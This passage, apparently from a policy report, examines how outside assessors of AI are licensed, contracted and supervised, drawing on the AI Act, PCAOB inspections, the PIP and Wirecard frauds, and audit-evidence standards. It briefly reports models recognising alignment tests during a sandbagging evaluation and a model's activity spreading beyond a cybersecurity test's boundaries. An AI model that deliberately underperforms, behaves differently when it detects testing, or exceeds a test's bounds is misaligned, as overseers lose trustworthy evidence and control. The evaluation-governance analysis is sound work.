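A European notified body needs permission from a government, and Article 31 of the AI Act sets the conditions. The body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in that system. Neither the body nor its senior managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or represent companies that are. They also may not do any work, particularly consulting, that could compromise their judgment. The body may still use an assessed system that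 it needs for its own operations.

Article 31 also requires a body to have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data. The body may hire outside specialists, but its own staff must know enough to judge the specialists' work. It must protect confidential information, have suitable cybersecurity, and carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

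An assessment body applies to the notifying authority in its own country, describing the kinds of AI it wants to assess. An accreditation certificate is useful evidence but isn't compulsory. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it isn't. The authority then monitors the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate a body whose competence it doubts.

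In July 2026 the digital omnibus added a list of codes that limit the scope of each designation. According to the European Union, one group covers products such as medical devices, another covers biometric systems, and a third covers the underlying AI technology. Expertise in face recognition therefore doesn't by itself qualify a body to assess a surgical robot. The omnibus also lets many bodies submit one application covering both the AI Act and the relevant product law.

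The temporary arrangement for existing product-safety bodies is looser. They may assess AI in the products they already cover if an authority, as part of their existing designation, checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31, which cover independence, outside activities, professional competence and staff. It is unclear how many can meet this condition, since an authority that vetted a lift inspector in 2018 is unlikely to have checked whether its engineers understood machine learning.

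By early December 2026, probably very few or no bodies had been designated under the AI Act itself. Before the omnibus took effect, Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device notified bodies, forecast that designation might not be able to begin until early 2027 because EU and national rules had to come first. Member states should have named the responsible authorities by August 2025. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the position was clear in only 9 of the 27 countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6. Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house in July, and TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection bodies, called in its statement *KI-MIG* for the designation process to follow quickly.

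### The PIP breast implants

Strict entry conditions don't guarantee that an assessor will do good work afterwards. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Several hundred thousand women around the world received its implants.

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large and experienced German firm. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It read the company's quality documents but never examined its business records or tested an implant. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to the police that he had told employees to hide the truth from the inspectors. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four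 years in prison.

PIP could prepare its paperwork for the auditors, but it was harder to hide that it had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was selling. Anyone who compared its gel purchases with its implant sales would have had good reason to open an implant to check the gel.

Victims then sued the certifier, with mixed results. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to do everything necessary to find out. The court left the question of when a certifier must compensate patients to national law.

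Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim later that year. In 2020 it ruled in another case that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. A Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

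European law now requires notified bodies to visit medical-device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. These visits will include companies that make diagnostic AI. The AI Act's own procedure doesn't explicitly require surprise visits, so a company that sells face recognition to shops may never receive one. Supervisors could close this gap by asking every notified body how many of its visits last year were unannounced.

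### How America inspects its auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, goes further than most accreditors by examining the evidence behind finished audits. Any firm that audits a company listed in America must register with it. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and those with 1 to 100 at least once every three years.

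The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They concentrate on the difficult parts, such as how the auditor tested a company's revenue. They read the working papers, in which the auditors recorded what they checked, and question the people who did the work. If the inspectors think the evidence was insufficient, they tell the audit firm in writing and consider its reply before publishing a report.

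A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The board found such deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four biggest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors seek out audits likely to have problems, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were false. The rates are still strikingly high for a rich, long-established profession with detailed standards. AI assessment has no comparable figure because nobody inspects the assessors' files.

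Inspection seems to improve audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their audit firms. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in America, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence on backchecks from Gujarat.

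The PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect and has to keep its choices secret. KPMG, one of the big four, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Its employees then improved the working papers for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI auditors would find it even harder to keep firms from predicting its choices, because there are so few frontier developers. It could instead inspect every audit of a frontier developer each year, which would be impossible in accounting.

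The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, not from the firms it inspects. It does depend on the government, because the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate on procedural grounds. That July the SEC's chairman asked the head of the board to resign, and she did. The SEC later installed new leadership and cut the board's 2026 budget. Anyone who copies this model should expect companies and firms that object to the regulator's work to take their complaints to politicians.

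### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would write standards for AI auditors, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope a non-profit could keep up with the industry better than a government agency can, and that government approval would give its standards legitimacy. In the meantime, they want companies, donors and insurers to fund a public analysis of how good existing audits are. That could start without legislation, though a study AI companies paid for would need protection from their influence.

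Inspectors who review accounting audits can rely on the auditor's file, but an AI auditor may not be allowed to keep one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The team might then leave with only its notes. The agreement would have to let the inspector see the same material, and the developer would have to preserve it. Otherwise the inspector could confirm that the auditor had written down a conclusion, but not that the evidence supported it.

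A new inspector would also need criteria for judging audits. The PCAOB can call an audit deficient because accountants broadly agree on what counts as sufficient evidence. An inspector of AI audits could start with basic questions, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported, whether it investigated surprising results, and whether the developer changed the conclusions. It could answer these without settling the science of dangerous capabilities. California's plan to license independent verification organisations will give the state some experience of supervision, but it won't create a national inspector.

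### Britain starts with the profession

The UK government considered stricter schemes and decided it was too early for them. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, compared certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms that employ them.

The department chose to begin with the professionals. It promised to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, then to work out which skills assessors need and what information companies should give them. A register or formal certificate for individuals might follow. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

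Its main reason was that an accreditor needs a stable standard to judge a firm against, and the standards for AI assurance were still immature. Accrediting firms at this stage could entrench poor methods or give customers false confidence. Britain also wants to develop its assurance industry. An earlier government study had counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the country. Many were small or sold it as a sideline, and an expensive licence could drive some of them out of the market.

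The proposal seems to identify the problem correctly, but its remedies are mild. A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and a careless firm has little reason to sign. Registering individuals also does nothing about pressure from their employers. Carl Bass was fully qualified, but Andersen still removed him from the Enron work. Britain could add a cheap safeguard now by asking firms that win government contracts to let an outsider reread a few of their assessments each year.

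### Too few assessors

Every form of licensing makes it harder to become an assessor, and AI already has too few assessors. Fathom describes the necessary expertise as split between professional auditors, who understand independence and evidence, and AI researchers, who know how models fail. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" because the surrounding profession doesn't exist yet.

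A government that tightens licensing without enough assessors can delay its own stricter rules, as the EU did with medical devices. After the PIP breast implant scandal, it made all its device assessors, called notified bodies, reapply under tougher rules. Only about 20 had passed when those rules took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers queued for certificates, and some threatened to withdraw products. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, which let them stay on the market under the weaker rules.

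The AI Act may repeat this. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of bodies able to review AI devices could hinder the whole law. Team-NB considers even the new deadline of August 2028 too early, because governments had already let almost two years pass without making designation possible, and assessments can't start until the bodies are in place. Its members will sell those assessments and want an easier path to designation, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the schedule supports their view. If the first applications go in early in 2027 and take a year, the bodies will have about six months to examine every product that needs a certificate by the deadline.

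Losing assessors can raise the average quality of those that remain. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small American audit firms had stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that the firms that left had tended to do poorer work than those that stayed. America had enough other accountants to take over their clients. Frontier AI has no spare evaluators, so a rule that removed even three or four competent ones would leave some risks with nobody to examine them.

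Liability involves a similar trade-off. Fathom reports that nobody knows who would pay if an AI system passed an evaluation and then caused harm, and that this uncertainty discourages firms from entering the field. Brown wants specialist insurance for assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors, provided they follow established best practice. That condition is essential, because blanket immunity would have left PIP's victims with no claim against the certifier. The victims spent more than a decade in court partly because the certifier's duties were unclear. A law that stated the duties plainly would help both careful assessors and victims.

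Licences can also be narrower. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities. A small team of biologists could then qualify to test whether a model helps people make pathogens, without showing that they can audit a data centre's security. Only the firm that leads an audit of the whole company would need the full licence, and it could hire the specialists.

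Voluntary assessments can train inspectors in the meantime. Germany's TÜV organisations have tried out a joint AI certification programme with a software company, a care-advice service and the police of Baden-Württemberg, and plan to start regular operation in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Inspectors who have examined a few dozen ordinary systems will be better prepared for the compulsory assessments, although this work won't teach them much about frontier models.

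When assessors are this scarce, a supervisor should make the first licence fairly easy to get and put most of its effort into inspecting the work. TÜV Rheinland and Arthur Andersen would have passed almost any entrance test. A new AI assessor could start with a provisional licence for a narrow task, and the inspector would reread all of its first few assessments and repeat some of the tests. The inspector would have to hire skilled people from the same small pool, but two or three experts probably do more good rechecking the work of ten firms than working for an eleventh.

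## Agreeing access and the terms of the engagement

Even an honest, licensed assessor can examine only what her contract allows. Suppose a developer asks her whether its new model could help with cyberattacks. It gives her the public version for three weeks and reserves the right to approve her report. She works carefully and truthfully reports that she found no evidence of danger. But the company's engineers use a version without safeguards, which her contract didn't mention and she never saw.

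### Steering an assessment by contract

A company can influence the result through at least five terms, and a clause can counter each of them.

| Term | What the company gains | A clause that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The assessor sees only the best-behaved model | *The company shall list every model it runs, including internal ones. The assessor chooses which to examine, and may add others if a finding points to them.* |
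| Short time | Nobody can follow up a strange result | *The assessor shall have at least 20 working days with the version intended for release. Days without working access do not count.* |
| Limited access | Hidden abilities and weak safeguards stay hidden | *The assessor shall have the same systems, records and staff contacts as the employees who assess the same risk, and enough computing power to repeat their tests.* |
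| Broad confidentiality | The assessor can't describe her findings, or what the company refused her | *Confidentiality covers trade secrets, customers' and personal data, and details that would help an attacker. It never covers the terms of this contract or a refusal of access.* |
| Veto over publication | Bad news stays private | *The company has 15 working days to mark confidential passages. It may not block or delay the rest.* |

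The wording is only a sketch, though the clauses on access and confidentiality borrow from the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026.

Scope is probably the easiest term to abuse, because a narrow scope looks reasonable. Brundage and colleagues call mistaking a part of a company for the whole an "abstraction error". A developer runs many models, including research versions and custom ones for particular customers, and an audit of the flagship reveals little about the others. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm when it works as an agent through a long chain of smaller steps. And a company may guard its public product well but leave its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) open to theft, which would give the thief the model without the product's safeguards.

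Assessors often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to run existing tests, but not to design a new one when a result looks odd. Developers reasonably object that a long assessment takes up staff time and can delay a launch. The assessor could do most of the work on an earlier version and use the last days to check that the final one behaves the same way.

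Too little computing power has much the same effect as too little time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the AI Security Institute, which raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. An assessor limited to the smaller budget would have made the model look safer than it was.

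An assessor may also be lenient with a company to keep access to its next model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the evaluators' ties to the industry, objects that the Forum's standard can't prevent this. A multi-year contract should therefore guarantee both the fee and access to every major release, and the company should be able to end it early only if a mediator confirms a serious breach.

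Free computing credits create the same dependence if the company can withdraw them at will. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. It found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing, funding or model access it needed never had more than partial independence. Credits should therefore be prepaid and irrevocable.

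### What each kind of access reveals

With interface-only access, also called black-box access, an assessor sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer does. Few outside evaluators had deeper access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. An assessor with interface-only access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to prove that a model lacks one, because the assessor may not have asked the right question.

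Some developers also show the assessor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can change how the assessor interprets a result. According to OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which would have been more reassuring if Apollo had seen only the answers. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison samples.

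Grey-box access also shows the assessor some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an assessor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The probabilities may show her that the answer is possible even if it never appears in her tests.

White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets the assessor train the model further to find out what a thief or a determined customer could turn it into. She can also look for signs that the model is hiding an ability.

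An assessor needs both the public model, to test its safeguards, and a version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do. If the public model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, she can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because people keep finding ways around refusals.

None of this shows her how the company behaves, so she also needs documents such as incident reports, internal risk assessments, minutes, and records of how the company used its computing power. Interviews can reveal where practice differs from the documents, for instance if staff routinely skip a review when a launch is late. The Forum's letter calls for candid one-to-one conversations, which is sensible because an engineer is unlikely to mention the skipped reviews in front of a manager.

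The EU's Code of Practice asks only for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues offer an interpretation in which interface-only access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access suits a significant jump in ability, and white-box access suits a radical one. But somebody, usually the developer, has to judge the size of the jump before the assessor has tested the model. It would be safer to start with deeper access for any new model and reduce it for updates that turn out to be minor.

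### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can write the same conclusion based on very different evidence. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, are meant to show this difference. The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on management representations, the company's formal statements that something is true.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
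|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Interface to several versions, with filters on or off; a few documents and interviews | Grey-box access, sample logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across teams | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |
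| **Reliance on management representations** | Heavy; the auditor takes most at face value | Moderate; direct evidence carries most weight, but the auditor assumes no active deception | Low; the auditor directly verifies all important safety claims | Minimal; the auditor plans for a company that cheats |
| **Can detect** | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy or safeguards | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
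| **Cannot detect** | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
| **Independence** | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts | Cooling-off periods, varied income, published terms | Someone other than the company pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |
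| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but stress that their cost figures are rough guesses. A million dollars isn't much for a frontier developer, and it would pay for a fairly small team. Six people at $300,000 a year each would cost $900,000 for six months, before any computing. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would collect at least $10 million from each company, enough for about ten audits at $1 million each.

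In January the authors judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Both depend on immature tools, such as those that would reliably account for everything a company's chips have computed. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, with serious investment.

Developers and evaluators have since tried some of what AAL-3 involves. METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 covered their internal models. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, and METR has had a team working this way at Anthropic since October.

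This goes well beyond the access in AAL-1, but AAL-3 also requires the auditor to monitor models and computing continuously, review major decisions as they happen, and get its funding from somewhere other than the audited company. Accenture's work at Anthropic fails the funding requirement because Anthropic is paying, however much Accenture's staff can see. METR meets it, though a single team would struggle to keep up with every important training run and launch. An engagement should be graded by the requirement it meets least well. Otherwise a company could advertise AAL-3 access while an assessor it had hired took most of its statements on trust.

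### The security objection

Developers worry, with some reason, that every extra person with deep access could leak information. Researchers have worked out details of models' internal design from the probabilities the models return. An assessor who serves several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. An evaluator given a version of the model without safeguards could also use it to help commit the crimes she was supposed to be testing for.

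Tests can also go wrong when everyone is honest. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that, at two outside testers, a model's activity had spread beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Some tests of this kind are run with safeguards deliberately lowered. Excluding outside testers wouldn't remove the danger, because developers have had similar trouble with their own agents, as the hacking of Hugging Face showed. The contract should still specify where the tests run, who watches them and who can stop them.

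Other industries have ways of showing secrets to outsiders, and the simplest is on-site work. The assessor reads sensitive papers in a supervised room and works on the company's computers, using an account that closes when the job ends, so the model weights never leave the building.

The drawback is that the company may be able to watch the assessor, see which tests she is preparing and adjust the model before she runs them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), one of the few papers on this problem, argues that without privacy for the evaluators, outsiders can't fully trust their independence or their results. The assessor should at least be able to bring her own tests on a device the company can't read.

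The idea of a clean team comes from company mergers, where a buyer needs to examine a competitor's secrets before the deal is done. Only a few people see the material, and they stay out of any decision in which knowing it would give them an unfair advantage. In an AI audit, two members of a team of ten might read the details of how a developer trains its models and agree not to work on a rival's audit for a year. The other eight would have to rely on what those two reported.

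A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts in its model, the assessor puts in her tests, and only the results come out. This would protect both sides, unlike on-site work. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried enclaves with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Enclaves are also awkward to run because all the parties have to be online at once.

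Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards like these can probably keep the risks manageable. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank whose project Google supported, has drawn up a matrix of access types and security risks. The matrix is useful because a company has to name the risk it fears instead of refusing access in general. The Forum's benchmark also helps, because if a developer already lets dozens of employees handle something, two vetted outsiders working under the same rules add little risk.

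### The terms on paper

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators rather than developers wrote these terms. Adan and colleagues summarise the standard as saying that an evaluator needs at least open-ended questioning of the model and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented.

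SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies the standard by asking for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and by disclosing in its public report if its access was too limited. Developers may read the report before publication and mark confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions.

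"Enough" is as vague as "appropriate", but under AEF-1 the evaluator decides what it means and can complain in public. The larger weakness is that AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't use it. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers.

OpenAI's contracts with outside testers gave the company much more control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from them. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first get OpenAI's written approval. The terms of the agreement are confidential, as are everything an unreleased model produces and any work a tester creates by using one.

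OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for a decision. "Unreleased" also covers individual versions of a model. OpenAI doesn't release models it keeps for internal use, and it normally doesn't release versions without safeguards, so the most worrying results are the most likely to need permission. But under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

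In practice, OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. SecureBio has also published its own assessment of GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's terms haven't stopped evaluators from publishing. But readers can't tell whether the company has ever refused permission, or whether an evaluator softened a draft to get it.

OpenAI also controls its own account of the tests. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks and test results at launch. It shows evaluators its summaries of their work before publishing them, so evaluators can object to a misleading summary but cannot stop OpenAI from publishing it.

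Apollo Research reports that some companies have published principles for outside assessments since making their September commitments, so newer contracts may be better. The Forum's letter sets a demanding target in which evaluators have employee-level access, can speak directly to the company's board, and are protected from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding over an unflattering finding.

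Two other documents from 2026 deal mainly with how to run a test, which a good contract alone can't settle. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators report exactly which claim they tested, which tools and budget the model had, and how they checked whether it cheated or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI also offers evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, which helps because a badly equipped model can look harmless, and provides records of the models' reasoning where needed. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, which is a reasonable minimum if they remain free to use something stronger.

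*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten government members include Britain, the United States and the EU. The AI Security Institute describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance, completed in July. It advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact model version and settings, and note whether safeguards were on. It covers only tests that software can mark, and leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. An assessor could follow all of its advice and still have access to the wrong model. Its advice on logs does suggest that the contract should let the assessor keep the logs of her tests.

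### When the company refuses

A developer may withhold evidence even under a good contract. Financial auditors call this a scope limitation, and the international standard ISA 705 sets out how to respond. If managers prevent an auditor from getting evidence, she first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she normally tells the directors who oversee them and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that also fails, her next step depends on how much could have gone undetected without the evidence.

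If the possible errors are serious but confined to one area, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which vouches for the rest of the accounts. If they could affect the accounts as a whole, she withdraws or declines to give an opinion. The American standard, AS 3105, is similar. Under it, an auditor normally gives no opinion if the client itself has significantly restricted the audit.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all its AI agents, and it refuses to hand over the research division's logs because they contain trade secrets. The assessor should ask for the refusal in writing and offer a secure alternative, such as letting two people read the logs on site. If the company still refuses, and research accounts for a small share of its agents, she could write:

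*Except for the research division's agents, whose logs the company withheld, we found that the company's monitoring met the criteria.*

If most of the agents work in research, an exception that large would leave almost nothing to vouch for:

*The company withheld the logs of most of its agents. We therefore give no conclusion on its monitoring.*

The company's reason for refusing makes no difference to this choice, because the evidence is missing even when the reason is good. For example, privacy law may forbid the company to share customers' conversations, and export controls may stop a foreign assessor from seeing technical details.

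The rule works in finance because companies need the auditor's opinion. The SEC won't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has declined to give one, so managers have a strong reason to hand over the records. A frontier developer can usually carry on as before if its assessor declines to give an opinion. It might also keep the refusal quiet, since a contract like OpenAI's, which makes its own terms confidential, could stop the assessor from explaining what she had asked for. The rule will have much more force once a law, an insurer or a large customer requires a conclusion, and once contracts allow the assessor to publish a refusal.

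Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the two accounting standards in support, but those standards only stop the auditor from vouching for the accounts and don't let her conclude that the accounts are wrong. There is a good argument for the tougher approach, since a company with something serious to hide would prefer "no conclusion" to a failure. Yet an assessor who reports a failure she hasn't seen is guessing. The criteria can solve this by putting the burden of proof on the company. If they require a developer to demonstrate that its monitoring works, and it withholds the logs, it has not met the requirement, and the assessor can fail it without guessing what the logs contain.

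## Checking records without relying on the company's word

Suppose a developer gives its assessor all the access she asks for and tells her that every model it released this year passed internal safety review. Most of her evidence will be documents the company's staff wrote, so she has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Ranking the evidence

Financial auditors have long had rules for this. Under the American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, and if it is an original and not a copy. Applied to the claim about safety reviews, the ranking looks roughly like this, with the strongest evidence at the top:

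| Kind of evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor sees or retrieves herself | She sits in on a review and exports the review records from the company's system | People behave better when somebody is watching, and staff may have edited the records earlier |
| What an outsider sends her directly | An outside laboratory confirms when it tested a model and what it found | The laboratory may depend on the company for work |
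| An outside document that the company passes on | The laboratory's report, as a PDF from the company | Staff may have altered it or held back a worse one |
| Company documents from the time | Minutes and sign-offs written before each launch | The review may have lasted five minutes |
| Company documents written for the assessment | A spreadsheet with a tick beside every model | The author knew what it had to show |
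| Management representations | A signed statement that every model passed | The signatory may be mistaken or lying |

The PCAOB warns that collecting more of the same type of evidence can't make up for its poor quality, and that questioning staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. If ten managers confirm that every model passed, all ten may have read the same spreadsheet. A signed representation is still useful because it makes a named person answerable if the claim is false, but it adds little reason to believe the claim.

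The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* points out that the most relevant information may not be the most reliable. A bill sent directly by a cloud provider is good evidence of how much computing the developer bought, but it can't show whether anyone reviewed the models. Minutes of a review meeting are less reliable, but they concern the review itself, so the assessor needs both.

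### Drawing a sample

A developer that counts every small update and every version customised for a client may have many thousands of review records. That is too many for an assessor to read, but she can check a random sample. Suppose 5% of the records break the rule, for instance because nobody signed off before the launch. If she draws 60 at random, the chance that they all follow the rule is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if she finds no violations in the 60, she has good evidence that fewer than 5% of all the records break the rule.

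An assessor who finds no bad records in a random sample of 60 has only weak evidence that there are none at all. If 1% of the records were bad, she would still have a 55% chance of seeing 60 clean ones. This matters because a single unreviewed model could be the dangerous one. The assessor should therefore read the record of every major launch and sample only the rest. She can't use the major launches to estimate how common bad records are elsewhere, because the auditing standard AS 1105 doesn't allow auditors to project results from items they picked deliberately.

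If the company chooses the 60 records, assessors learn almost nothing about the others. A company with 10,000 records could produce 60 compliant ones even if the other 9,940 broke the rule.

The company can also compromise a fairly drawn sample if it has time to alter the records. An assessor who names her 60 records on Monday and receives them on Friday gives the staff four days to add missing signatures, much as KPMG's employees improved the working papers they knew inspectors would read. She should first get a complete, numbered list, then select records from it with her own random numbers and retrieve the files the same day.

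### Records that are missing from the list

Suppose the developer released 200 models, reviewed 180 of them and gave the assessor a list of the 180. Every record she samples from that list will be genuine and in order, but even if she reads all 180, she won't learn about the other 20 models from them.

To find models that nobody reviewed, an auditor has to start with evidence that exists whether or not a model was reviewed, such as a charge for computing power, and look for the matching record. If a cloud provider billed the developer for 50 million chip-hours, and the listed models, failed experiments and customer traffic account for 47 million, the company has to explain the other 3 million. The same method would have exposed PIP, which sold far more breast implants than it could have filled with the approved gel it bought. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see how a company allocates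 its computing power.

The assessor should get the cloud bill directly from the provider rather than from the developer. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own stakes in AI developers that rent computers from them, so they aren't entirely disinterested. If a developer has its own data centres, there is no cloud bill, and the assessor would have to rely on electricity bills and chip deliveries, which are less precise.

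Computing accounts are also better at revealing large models than small changes. Retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original, and would easily go unnoticed among 3 million unexplained hours. To catch it, the assessor could compare the list with customers' invoices or with the names of the models running on the company's servers.

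### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. That was about a quarter of its balance sheet, according to The Irish Times. EY, one of the big four accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for a decade.

Wirecard claimed that partner firms in Dubai, Manila and Singapore processed card payments on its behalf, and that much of the money it earned this way sat in bank accounts run by a trustee. Fortune (2020) cites a Financial Times report that between 2016 and 2018 EY checked the money at Singapore's OCBC Bank using screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee, although it could have asked the bank.

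The German parliament appointed investigators from another accounting firm, Rödl & Partner, to read EY's files. Their *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) recounts how EY dealt with PayEasy, the partner in Manila, which supposedly owed Wirecard €62.5 million at the end of 2014. In March 2015 an EY employee went to PayEasy's address and learned that the company had moved out. Its website didn't work, and the telephone number in its official filing was always busy. The corporate registry still listed PayEasy but couldn't confirm whether it was active.

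EY apparently took these problems to Wirecard's management. Someone who signed as PayEasy's financial controller replied in emails to Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, who forwarded them to the finance chief, who forwarded them to EY. The investigators found no sign that EY had checked the emails, and EY recorded no objections in its memo on the matter. Rödl & Partner classed the emails as internal company evidence because they had reached EY through Wirecard's executives.

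The trustee's letters were also weak evidence. Those for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and the investigators found no proof that the trustee had sent them to EY directly. One letter, confirming €84 million, was a PDF in which a reader could drag the signature and company stamp around the page.

EY had also visited one partner a year, obtained confirmations of balances from the partners themselves, and made test purchases on websites. But the confirmations were independent evidence only if the partners were independent of the company, and the test purchases proved only that some customers were real, not that they spent hundreds of millions of euros.

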